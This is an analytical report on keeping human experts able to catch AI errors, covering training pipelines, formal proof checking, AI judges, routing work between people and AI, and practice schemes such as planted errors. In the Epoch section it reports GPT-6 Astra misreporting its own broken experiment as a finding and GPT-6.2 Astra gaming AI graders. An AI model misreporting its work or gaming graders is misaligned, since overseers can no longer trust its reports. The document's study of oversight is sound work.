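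The payroll study is weak evidence that something like this may be happening. So far, employers have adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, not by cutting their base pay. This is what we would expect if wages could not fall far enough to make beginners worth hiring, though many other things can keep wages from falling.

Becker's argument alone does not imply that too few people get trained, because trainees who could borrow against their future earnings would buy as much training as was worthwhile to them. But some of the benefit of training goes to people who have no part in the decision. A reviewer who catches a dangerous error in 2036 protects patients or clients, and that benefit may not show up in the reviewer's salary or the first employer's profits. A firm can also plan to hire experienced people from its rivals, which works only while some rivals still train people.

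These incentives are weaker where staff rarely leave, because the employer then gets more of the benefit of training them. Professional rules can also force employers to train people. Neither guarantees enough practice, since Beane's surgical trainees were in formal training programmes and still got too little.

### Could AI produce experts faster?

An optimist could reply that apprenticeship was never very efficient. A junior may learn little from the hundredth standard lease, and an AI tutor could offer harder cases and immediate feedback. If more trainees became competent as a result, a smaller intake would matter less, as in the last row of the insurer's table.

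Chess provides the best support for this. Yao cites research finding that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. Official contests ban computers, so these players had become better at playing without help. But a chess computer replaces the opponent and the player still has to find the moves, while an AI that drafts contracts does the learner's own work.

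Results from AI tutors are promising but less conclusive. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students learned more from an AI tutor, in less time, than from an active class. The tutor made them work through the reasoning themselves, but the researchers tested them right after the lessons, not later without the tutor. A review of *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education* reports that trainees gained more medical knowledge from AI-assisted teaching adjusted to their level than from traditional teaching. People need this kind of knowledge to notice an AI's mistakes, though it may not be enough. New call center agents also became proficient faster with AI, but they had access to it at the time.

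The tools that did no harm were designed for teaching, but most beginners at work use AI designed to finish the job. Among the people Liu and colleagues left free to choose, 61% mainly asked for answers. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 85.5% of medical trainees already used AI for tasks such as clinical decisions and research, but 97.1% had received no formal instruction in it. The paper also describes a second-year trainee doctor who struggled to explain the reasoning in a flawless AI-generated note. A supervisor could not have detected this difficulty from the note alone.

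## Could oversight work without people who can do the task themselves?

A shrinking supply of experts would matter less if something else could catch AI errors. People already rely on much work they could not do themselves, and few accountants check a spreadsheet's sums by hand. An employer can have software check an AI's output, ask a second AI to review it, audit the results later, and keep a few specialists for whatever those methods can't handle.

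These checks do not have to be perfect. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors a month. A skilled reviewer who catches 60 of them leaves 40. Two automatic checks that each catch 70% leave only 9, provided the second also catches 70% of the errors the first missed. An employer with such checks might reasonably let the reviewer's skill decline.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the best support for the view that oversight could work without people who can do the task themselves. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof consists of small logical steps, and a program confirms that each one is valid. Anthropic used AI to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) describes how a mathematician ran out of memory trying to check it, then succeeded on a machine with 96 processor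 cores. The check required more computing power but didn't require people able to follow all 13 million lines.

Such checks can establish that a theorem is true before many people understand why. News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026) reports that, after computer checks, the communities around Lean and its mathematics library declared full confidence in an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Explaining the argument to other mathematicians was a separate challenge.

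Lean confirms that a proof establishes a particular statement, but a person still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so people would discover the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote a version covering only the case where the first two numbers are equal, it would be true and fairly easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

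Reading a theorem's statement can be a lot of work. In one formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

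Sometimes the code proves something other than a paper's main result. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. In around 38 of those cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the code had passed the check could easily have assumed so.

### What the physicists had to judge

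OpenAI also brought five outside experts a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a consistent mathematical theory. A computer can determine whether such a proof is valid, but the experts still spent weeks examining it and withheld the proof materials during their review. At the start of November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

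By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found a problem of the more dangerous kind. They concluded that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on. Lean could not have found either problem, because it has no information about what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory or who had which idea first.

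The case supports both sides. Five people settled in weeks a question that might have taken a field years to check by hand. But they needed to know the subject well enough to notice that a correct theorem fell short of the announced one, and to say what theorem would be sufficient.

Other automatic checks depend on experts in the same way. Software can confirm that a draft contract contains every clause on a checklist, but a lawyer has to write the checklist and notice when a deal needs something not on it. Programmers write tests for code and may trust them too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed.

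### AI judges of research proposals

No program can confirm that a research idea is worth pursuing, so an employer who wants to assess ideas without experts would have to rely on an AI's judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. An AI wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

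The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with that researcher on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. None of the other models did clearly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

The human figure of 77%, however, covers only pairs that Baig and colleagues had chosen because one proposal seemed clearly better. Before the discussions, and without selecting for confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements arose because someone had misread a proposal, and a commenter on *TASTE* estimated that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The test is better evidence that AI judges cannot yet replace these experts than that the experts are good judges.

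Fable 5's mistakes also followed a pattern. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall figure was 60%, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. In those cases models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. Developers can probably correct a bias like this, but Baig and colleagues could find it only because they had experts' judgements to compare with the models'.

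### Grading by hand at Epoch

Automatic scores can hide differences that people notice. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of an index that Epoch AI, a research organisation, compiles from many standard AI tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch gave them and four other models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2. None of the six models fully met the standard on any task.

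*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader has to recognise this kind of error. Someone who had run such experiments would suspect the setup, while a reader without that experience might find the conclusion interesting.

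According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's grades reflect one organisation's standards, and the October round had only 11 tasks. A different employer might rank the models differently. Epoch also needed less human work as the project went on. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Most people can tell when a chart is cluttered, even if they couldn't draw a better one.

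### Dividing the checking between people and AI

If AI judges are good at some cases and bad at others, an employer could use them only where they are confident. Jain and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied this for checking facts in AI-generated text. An AI rater judged each claim and reported its confidence, and the system used a person's rating instead when that confidence was low. This was more accurate than relying on either people or the AI alone. Jain and colleagues also gave people AI help with their own ratings. People relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and explanation. Showing them only the evidence it had found worked better.

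Suppose a company has 1,000 claims to check, and its human raters are right 85% of the time on any kind.

| | AI confident | AI unsure | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 800 | 200 | |
| AI alone | 760 right | 120 right | 880 |
| People alone | 680 right | 170 right | 850 |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 760 right | 170 right | 930 |

The combination gets 50 more claims right than the AI alone, with a fifth of the human work. But it allocates tasks as learning to defer does, and it affects the raters' practice in the same way. They stop seeing the 800 claims on which the AI is confident, including the 40 it gets wrong. If seeing only difficult claims eventually lowered their accuracy on these claims to 60%, the combined system would do no better than the AI alone.

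The company also needs to know that the AI's confidence is a reliable sign that it is right. Tomašev and colleagues cite research showing that AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. To test for this, the company would need people to check a random sample of the claims on which the AI is confident. That would give them some practice on ordinary claims, but the test works only if they can still recognise an error.

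### Who checks the AI checkers?

Employers have good reason to want automatic graders, since expert grading is slow and expensive, according to the research organisation RAND. But RAND also notes that AI judges are biased and can diverge from experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* offers a statistical framework for assessing how reliable such graders are. A company can use statistics to get more out of a limited number of expert judgements, but not to determine what a good answer is.

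A company can test an AI checker with less expertise by planting errors. It can change a figure in a correct report and see whether the AI checker flags it. The company doesn't need an expert to recognise the error because it already knows where the error is. This works well for mistakes that someone has already thought of, but it is less useful for a case like Epoch's, where the numbers in the report could all be accurate and the interpretation wrong.

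A second AI is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the example at the start of this section, two checks that each catch 70% of errors leave 9 out of 100. If both miss the same errors, 30 get through, as many as with one check. A person who catches only 40% of those 30 would leave 18. A fairly weak human reviewer can therefore help more than another good AI, as long as the person's mistakes are different.

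There are signs that AI models make some of the same mistakes. Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model reviewing its own work would tend to approve it. Mowshowitz's impression in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) is that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wants it. Neither source measures how often a separate checker misses the same errors as the model it checks. An employer would need that figure before replacing a human reviewer with a second AI, and it could differ for each pair of models and each kind of work.

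Human and AI mistakes may also come to overlap. Developers commonly train AI models on people's ratings, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which poor oversight affects later training. If raters approve fluent but wrong answers, a model trained on their ratings may learn to write more such answers, and an AI judge trained the same way may learn to approve them.

### Audits and a few specialists

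An employer could let the AI work unchecked and look for errors afterwards. This suits work that people can undo. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one or making a financial trade. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim can pay it later, but a hospital that discovers a missed cancer after two years may be too late to help the patient.

Some errors also come to light without any expert. For example, customers have a reason to complain when an insurer's AI wrongly refuses their claims. They have no such reason when it pays inflated ones, so an insurer that judged its AI by complaints alone would miss those errors and might make the AI more generous without realising it. To find the inflated claims, it would need an auditor who could recognise them. In the contract lawyer's case, a missing clause may not matter until a dispute years later,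 by which time the firm may have used the same draft hundreds of times.

Keeping a small group of experts is more promising, and the Yang–Mills committee shows how much five people can do. The limit is how much work each expert can oversee, which management researchers call the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. Suppose a law firm produces 10,000 contracts a year with AI and keeps five lawyers, who each spend 900 hours a year on review and the rest of their time drafting. At an hour per contract, they can review 4,500, fewer than half. They could easily review the 1,000 most difficult contracts, but a person or an AI would first have to select them, and an AI that fails to detect a missing clause will not flag the draft for review.

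A small group is also vulnerable to departures. If two of the five lawyers leave in the same year, the firm loses 40% of its ability to review, and replacing them may take a decade. Still, five lawyers who regularly draft contracts are probably better overseers than 50 who only approve them, and keeping five in practice costs much less than keeping all 50 in practice.

### Skills that nobody needs any more

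The most radical reply is that many of the lost skills were only a means of getting the work done. Few people regret that clerks no longer add long columns of figures by hand. If a machine does a task reliably and cheaply, practising it takes time from something more useful, and a patient may be better off with a doctor who spends that time on another skill.

This is convincing for arithmetic because a calculator's task has an exact definition and a second, independently designed calculator can check the answer. Lean is making the skill of finding invalid steps in proofs less necessary in the same way, since nobody has to read millions of lines to find one. But it makes the skill of reading definitions more valuable. Mathematicians have usually learned to recognize good definitions partly by trying to prove things with them. Whether someone could learn to judge definitions without proving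 much is an open question, and the answer would determine how much of the older skill is obsolete.

An employer also cannot tell that a skill is obsolete just because nobody has missed it lately. The accountants who relied on software to track depreciation had no use for the skill until the firm stopped using the software. It is safer to ask what would happen if the AI were wrong, who or what would detect the error, and whether that would be soon enough. If only someone who knows how to do the task would detect it, the skill is still necessary, even if people use it once a year.

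### Where expertise is still needed

The need for overseers who can do the work themselves falls most when someone can define a correct result exactly in advance, or when mistakes show up quickly and are easy to reverse. Many jobs combine such tasks with others where judging the result means deciding what the work should have contained, and those still need people who can do the work.

| Work | What can catch errors without an expert in the task | What still needs an expert |
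|---|---|---|
| Formal proofs | A program that checks each step | Whether the theorem is the one announced |
| Simple charts | Any careful reader | Whether the data support the point |
| Insurance claims | Complaints about wrong refusals | Inflated claims and new kinds of fraud |
| Contracts | A checklist of standard clauses | A clause that only this deal needs |
| Cancer screening | Cancers that appear later | Finding them early enough to treat |
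| Research proposals | Nothing reliable yet | Most of the judgement |

In most of these rows, automatic checks replace the more routine checking and leave the part that requires the most experience. An employer may therefore need far fewer experts, but it will find them harder to train without the routine work.

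## What kind of practice keeps people able to catch errors?

An employer that needs only a few experts can spare the time to keep them in practice, but an hour of practice may help a lot or hardly at all. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993), the best-known account of the difference, defines deliberate practice as activities designed, usually by a teacher, to improve a learner's performance. Each activity has a specific goal, often to correct a weakness. It takes effort but is within the learner's reach, and the teacher makes it harder as the learner improves. The learner gets immediate feedback on each attempt, then tries the same or a similar task again.

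Ordinary work rarely offers all of this. A baseball batter may get 5 to 15 pitches in a three-hour game, and only one or two may test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a pitcher, the same batter gets several hundred chances. Mistakes at work also have serious consequences, so people stick to methods they know and can perform well below their best for years. Ericsson and colleagues cite a 1922 report in which typesetters with about ten years' experience improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when offered a bonus for better work.

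Approving AI output offers even less practice. If a lawyer reviews 900 AI drafts a year and 1% contain an error, the lawyer has nine chances to catch one. The other 891 drafts need only a signature. At the laboratory miss rate for such rare targets, the lawyer would miss about three of the nine errors and might never find out.

### How much practice explains

Ericsson and colleagues claimed that differences in how well people perform are largely due to differences in practice. Macnamara and colleagues (2014) tested this by pooling 88 studies in *Deliberate practice and performance in music, games, sports, education, and professions*. According to the corrected results in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, practice explained 14% of the variation in performance between people overall. It explained 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports,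 5% in education and 1% in professions. Even in music, where the theory began, *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* reports an average correlation of 0.48 between practice and performance, compared with 0.70 in the original study of violinists.

The 1% doesn't mean that practice is useless for training overseers. If every lawyer in a firm had practised for the same number of hours, practice would explain none of the differences in skill between them, even if they had all learned through practice. Hambrick and colleagues, who are among the theory's main critics, accept that training can produce massive improvements.

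The studies also measured practice loosely. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) object in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that some counted the hours nurses had spent at lectures and seminars. They kept only the 14 of the 88 studies in which people had practised individually to improve, with or without a teacher. Practice explained 29% of the variation in these studies, or 61% after correcting for measurement errors, such as people misremembering how much they had practised.

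Hambrick and colleagues reply that the size of this correction depends on how bad people's memories are. With a reliability that Ericsson had accepted in earlier work, the 61% falls to 46%. They also show that Ericsson's definition kept changing on whether a teacher had to design the practice or learners could design it themselves. In 2014 he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some that he had previously cited as support. These changes in what counts as evidence make his theory hard to test.

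An employer can leave much of this dispute unsettled, because both sides agree that some kinds of practice are much better than others. Debatin, Hopp and colleagues (2021), in *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size*, followed the ratings of 178 chess players over a year. Practice predicted improvement more than three times as strongly among players who reported highly individualised, high-quality training as among those who reported an average level of it. But the players rated their own training with a single question, and those who had improved may have rated it more generously. It is less clear that people need a coach. In the 14 studies that Ericsson and Harwell kept, practice with a teacher predicted performance only slightly better than practice without one, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

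Keeping a skill is also different from building it. Ericsson and Harwell describe expert pianists aged 52 to 68 who matched young experts on musical tasks if they still practised for 10 to 15 hours a week. The older pianists had practised for about 58,000 hours in total, against 18,000 for the young ones, but their practice over the past ten years predicted their performance best, so recent practice mattered for them as it did for pilots. Few employers would pay for 10 hours of practice a week. A contract reviewer can probably manage with less than a concert pianist, but this evidence doesn't show how much less.

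### Ways to put practice back

Employers have several ways to add practice to a job that AI has taken over. They exercise different abilities.

| Design | Doing the task | Finding errors | Staying attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator sessions | Yes | If the exercises contain faults | Only during the session |
| Spaced refreshers | Yes | If the exercises contain faults | Only during the session |
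| Answering before seeing the AI's answer | Yes | Yes, by comparison | Yes |
| Regular work with the AI off | Yes | Not the AI's errors | Probably |
| Planted errors | No | Yes | Yes |

Planted errors might therefore help a handler like Carla, who missed rare errors, but they would do little for Amir, who could no longer decide motor claims.

### Simulators and refreshers

A simulator lets people practice handling rare problems often, without harming anyone, and gives them immediate feedback, which can correct a false impression of their own ability. Tsim and colleagues describe a study of 80 student teams treating simulated patients, in which teachers rated the teams' diagnostic accuracy at 23% to 74%, while the students' confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. Discussing the case as a team narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy but did not close it.

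For office work, a folder of old cases could serve as a simulator. Suppose the law firm gives each lawyer 16 old drafts a year, eight of which contain errors that later led to disputes. At an hour per draft, this takes two working days, or less than 2% of the lawyer's 900 hours of review. The lawyer encounters almost as many errors as in a year of ordinary work and is told about every one they miss. To practise drafting as well, they could write the main clauses before reading the old version, though that would take longer.

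It is uncertain how well such training carries over to surprises at work. Training did not seem to help Casner's pilots when instruments failed without warning. Perhaps they knew in training that a fault was coming, so they practised dealing with it but not noticing it. A firm could reduce this problem by varying the errors in its training and including plenty of drafts without errors.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which airport screeners needed recurrent computer-based refresher training, as well as initial training, to keep detecting threats. International regulations require both kinds of training. Screeners are practising recognition, because many objects look very different in an X-ray image. This is closer to reading medical scans than to judging what a contract should contain.

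The right interval between practice sessions depends on how fast the skill fades. If people lose half their gains in about six months, as they do on average with physical skills, a yearly refresher will leave them rusty for much of the year. Relearning is usually faster than learning, so several short sessions may be more useful than one long course.

### Answering first and working without AI

A reviewer who has to decide a case before seeing the AI's answer does the task themselves and can then compare the two answers. In a similar pattern that Sánchez calls calibrated reliance, a doctor forms hypotheses before consulting the AI, treats its output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. Sánchez offers this as a way of thinking about the problem and says nobody has demonstrated an effect on patients.

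Comparing a decision with the AI's answer gives useful feedback only when the AI is right. A claims handler who decides correctly and then switches to the AI's wrong answer learns a bad habit. To prevent this, the insurer needs to settle disagreements another way, such as by a colleague's opinion or the eventual outcome of the claim.

Answering first on every case would also remove most of the time saved by using AI. Suppose a handler needs 12 minutes to decide a claim alone and 3 minutes to check the AI's decision. Checking 100 claims takes 5 hours, while deciding them all alone takes 20. If the handler practices by answering first on a random ten and checks the rest, the total is about 6.5 hours, plus any time spent on disagreements.

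Working with the AI off gives similar practice, but without an AI answer to compare with one's own. The evidence for it is mixed. Pilots who regularly worked unaided flew better, and detection held steady at the Japanese colonoscopy centre, where doctors also regularly worked unaided. But the Polish doctors did the same and found fewer adenomas. If they had developed a habit of waiting for the AI, more hours without it might not have been enough to break that habit.

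People working without AI also get little feedback unless someone checks their work. At little extra cost, an employer could run the AI afterwards and show the worker any differences, so that the worker answers first and then sees the AI's answer. In colonoscopy, the software could analyse a recording, but the patient might need a second examination if it found something the doctor had missed.

### Planted errors at airports

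Airports already plant errors in live work on a large scale. Threat image projection software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' real bags, typically 1% to 4% of them, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the threat was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) reports that screeners also get a message when they miss a fake threat. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who score below a set level.

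The US Transportation Security Administration's page *Threat Image Projection* describes the system as on-the-job training that keeps officers "focused and attentive". The study by Buser and colleagues supports a narrower claim, that planted errors can measure how good someone is at finding real ones. They analysed 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the false threats were also more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items. The study had no comparison group working without false threats, so it does not show that they improved detection.

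Even when used only to measure performance, the method needs many cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 false threats per screener gave a reasonably reliable score, provided the threats were not too easy. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a screener would see that many in about 3,400 bags. At the same rate, a lawyer who reviewed 900 drafts a year would need nearly four years.

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence that planting errors improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls on 250 screens, only 10% of which had a T. When the researchers mixed in planted Ts, or added a block of practice screens in which half had a T, students found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms. This took 50 extra screens, a fifth more work. In a later experiment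 with two kinds of target, planting raised detection of ordinary targets from 68% to 76% but required a third more screens.

Airports may gain less than these results suggest. In the first experiment, planted Ts raised the share of screens with a target from 10% to 25%. If an airport plants threats in 3% of bags, threats will still be rare.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carries over to other errors. Students looked for both Ts and Os, and some students saw planted targets of only one kind. Those students got better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggests that this happened because students first looked at items resembling the target planted most often. The improvement seems to have come from making such targets appear more common, and the feedback after each planted target was not the main cause.

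Practice does carry over somewhat to other errors of the same type. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched bags for guns and knives, and a block of practice images helped even though it showed different guns and knives from the real search. So a firm that plants wrong figures in contracts will probably help its lawyers catch other wrong figures, but it probably won't help them notice more missing clauses. The firm could also delete clauses from some drafts, but it couldn't plant a kind of error that nobody there had thought of. It would also need a reliable way to correct every planted error before a contract reached a client.

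### Proposals for training doctors

Medical educators have begun to propose rules for when trainees should use AI. Tsim and colleagues propose a framework called SCAN (Substitute, Complement, Aid and Non-Negotiable). AI substitutes for learners who cannot yet do a task and aids those who lead the work and judge the AI's suggestions. It complements more expert learners on tasks that neither could do alone. Non-negotiable tasks are those that a human expert must teach without AI. As learners improve, they should do their tasks more independently.

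Like deliberate practice, SCAN fits the work to the individual, but it asks learners to judge their own ability. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, in which 95% to 98% overestimated their performance. A supervisor may therefore have to choose the category. Someone else also has to check the work in which AI substitutes for the learner, because by definition the learner can't.

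The framework is still a proposal, though researchers could test its predictions. Some related ideas have already been tested. Tsim and colleagues report that a tool for comparing confidence with performance improved beginners' reasoning in patient simulations, but this does not show that they would catch more AI errors. In a more relevant trial, described by Sánchez, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice. Knowing that an AI makes mistakes is evidently not enough, and people also need practice at finding them.

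## Could the rule that allocates work protect human skill?

Someone has to schedule the practice that keeps overseers able to catch errors, and the software that hands out the work could do it. Learning to defer gives each case to whoever is more likely to be right, which is why the claims handler stopped seeing travel, motor and home claims. A designer could instead have the software choose the allocation with the highest total of present accuracy and the future value of practice. The handler would then get a case when

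P(handler is right | case) + v ≥ P(AI is right | case).

Here v is the future value of practising on the case, measured in correct decisions. If deciding a travel claim today lets the handler prevent 0.06 errors later, v is 0.06. That is more than the AI's lead of five percentage points (0.05), so the handler gets the claim.

A fixed v would work badly. If v were always 0.03, the handler would get every motor and home claim, where the AI leads by only one and two points, but still no travel claims. A handler probably learns less from the hundredth motor claim of the month than from the first. So v should shrink as the handler gets more practice at one kind of claim, and grow again when they go without that practice. An insurer can approximate this by reserving a small share of each kind of claim for the handler.

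### What ten claims a month cost

If the insurer reserves a random tenth of the travel, motor and home claims for the handler, the handler gets ten travel claims a month, and accuracy on travel claims falls from 90% to 89.5%. Across all three kinds, the office makes 0.8 more errors a month. Its overall accuracy falls from 82.5% to 82.3%, so it loses a tenth of the accuracy it gained from routing.

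The insurer gets this back if practice makes the handler good enough at reviewing the claims the AI still decides. The table shows how much difference the practice must make, assuming the handler reviews all of those claims and every error costs the same.

| Kind of claim | Extra errors a month from reserving ten claims | AI's errors in the other 90 | Extra share of those errors the handler must catch |
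|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 0.5 | 9 | 5.6 points |
| Motor | 0.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 points |
| Home | 0.2 | 18 | 1.1 points |

Motor claims are the best ones to practise on, because the AI is barely more accurate than the handler and still makes plenty of errors for a reviewer to catch. Practice leads to more errors if it starts late. If the handler's accuracy on travel claims had already fallen to 70%, reserving ten claims would add two errors a month instead of half an error.

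### Why the value of practice is hard to measure

The insurer can estimate present accuracy from its records, but to estimate v, it would have to know how many errors the handler would have missed without the practice. It could compare two handlers for a year, one with reserved travel claims and one without, but each would review only about 110 to 120 of the AI's errors on travel claims. If they caught around 60%, chance alone would typically shift the gap between the two by six or seven points, more than the 5.6 points the insurer is looking for. The value of practice also depends on how long the handler stays and on whether another check would have caught the same errors.

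Reserved claims do keep the handler's record up to date. If the handler's true accuracy is 85%, the recorded accuracy has a standard error, or typical chance error, of about 11 percentage points after one month and 3 after a year. The insurer could therefore detect a fall to 70% within a year, but probably not within a month. The record measures how well the handler decides claims, not how well they catch the AI's mistakes, since the AI would have got only about one of the ten travel claims wrong.

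*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes testing people directly, on cases whose errors the organisation already knows. It estimates that a test using 100 cases with errors and 100 without could distinguish reviewers who catch half the errors from those who catch 90%. A test of that size could not detect the skill people lose in a single period.

A tenth may also be too little. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) simulates people who must do some of their tasks without AI. Reserving 10%, 20% or 30% of tasks raised their long-run capability by 37%, 92% or 163%, so each further tenth helped more than the one before. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, if forgetting is twice as strong as learning, someone who does a tenth of their tasks alone ends up with a skill of only 0.05. Both models assume skill depends on the share of work people do without AI. If it instead depends on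 the number of cases, a large insurer could reserve a much smaller share than a small one.

### Running the AI as a second reader

The insurer can lower the risk by having the AI also decide the reserved claims after the handler has answered. If the AI's answer stands whenever they disagree, customers get the same decisions as before and the handler still practises. But a handler who knows that their answer never changes the decision may not try very hard.

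A colleague could settle the disagreements instead. Suppose the insurer either pays or refuses each travel claim, and the handler, the AI and the colleague make unrelated mistakes. The handler and the AI would disagree on about two claims in ten. If the colleague is also right 85% of the time, about 0.5 decisions in ten would be wrong, compared with 1 for the AI alone and 1.5 for the handler alone. The gain would be smaller if the same difficult claims misled all three.

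Deciding the ten claims and settling the disagreements would take nearly two hours longer than reviewing the AI's decisions. This approach is also impossible for some work, such as surgery, because two surgeons cannot each perform the same operation and compare results.

### DeepMind's two proposals

In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two changes to software that delegates work. The first is to "occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks that would otherwise go to an AI, to maintain their skills. Reserving a random tenth of tasks for people, as with the insurer, is a version of this, but Tomašev and colleagues don't say how many tasks to reserve or how to choose them. The second change could require experts to explain their judgements in detail or describe in advance how the work could fail.

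The other proposal is for junior staff. The software would track what each person can do and assign tasks at the edge of their ability. AI agents would share the work and supply templates, then withdraw this help as the person improved. A new claims handler might start on ordinary home claims with an outline from the AI, then decide them alone, and later move on to unusual ones.

Choosing cases to suit the learner makes the learner's record harder to interpret. A newcomer who gets 85% of selected claims right might do much worse on the ordinary mix. The insurer would need to include some random claims to know when the newcomer was ready to review the AI. Tomašev and colleagues proposed both ideas but did not build either.

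### Making delegation less attractive

Many workers decide what to give an AI, so changing a router would not affect them. Huang and Vishnoi derive three interventions from their model for people who delegate based on how well the AI performs.

The first adds a penalty, λ, for using the AI. This could represent a worker's own resolve to practise or an extra step that an employer requires. Without it, a learner with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 30% of tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.9 eventually loses all skill. If λ is 0.24, the AI is only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5, and the learner reaches full skill. A λ of 0.15 makes the AI exactly as attractive as the learner's own work, but the learner is already delegating too much to maintain their skill, so the AI soon looks better again. Both values of λ are far larger than the penalty for the AI's actual errors, 0.01, so a mild reminder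 to practise would probably not help this learner.

Another intervention makes people reduce their reliance faster when they outperform the AI. In the model, doubling the speed of this response lets more people keep their skill. It doesn't help a motor claims handler who is a point behind the AI, because the response begins only once the person is ahead.

The third is a penalty for AI-written work that a teacher detects. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would only make an AI with a skill of 0.9 as attractive as one with a skill of 0.68, which is still higher than the learner's 0.6. An employer who has asked staff to use AI would also have little reason to punish them for it.

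### What researchers and employers have tried

No published system appears to route whole cases between people and AI to preserve human skill. A router that tracks changes in people's accuracy, like the one Mou and colleagues built, would give a handler who was out of practice even fewer cases.

The closest thing to such a rule that has been tested is a driving assistant. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistant, which gave equal weight to driving well now and learning to drive better. Its software estimates how much a driver could learn in a situation by how much novices' results improve there when they get help. Situations that are too easy or too hard score low because help makes little difference. The software then steers the driver towards situations with high scores.

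Sixty people, mostly university students, practised racing or parallel parking in a simulator and drove without help before and after. In racing, a new assistant that adjusted how much it helped improved unassisted lap times about five times as much as ordinary shared control did. Drivers using it had fewer than half as many collisions during practice as those who practised without help, though the group without help improved their lap times most. Each group had only ten people, sessions lasted about an hour, and nobody tested whether the gains lasted. The experiment supports designing one rule for both performance during practice and later unassisted skill, but the software adjusted help within a task and did not decide who should do the task.

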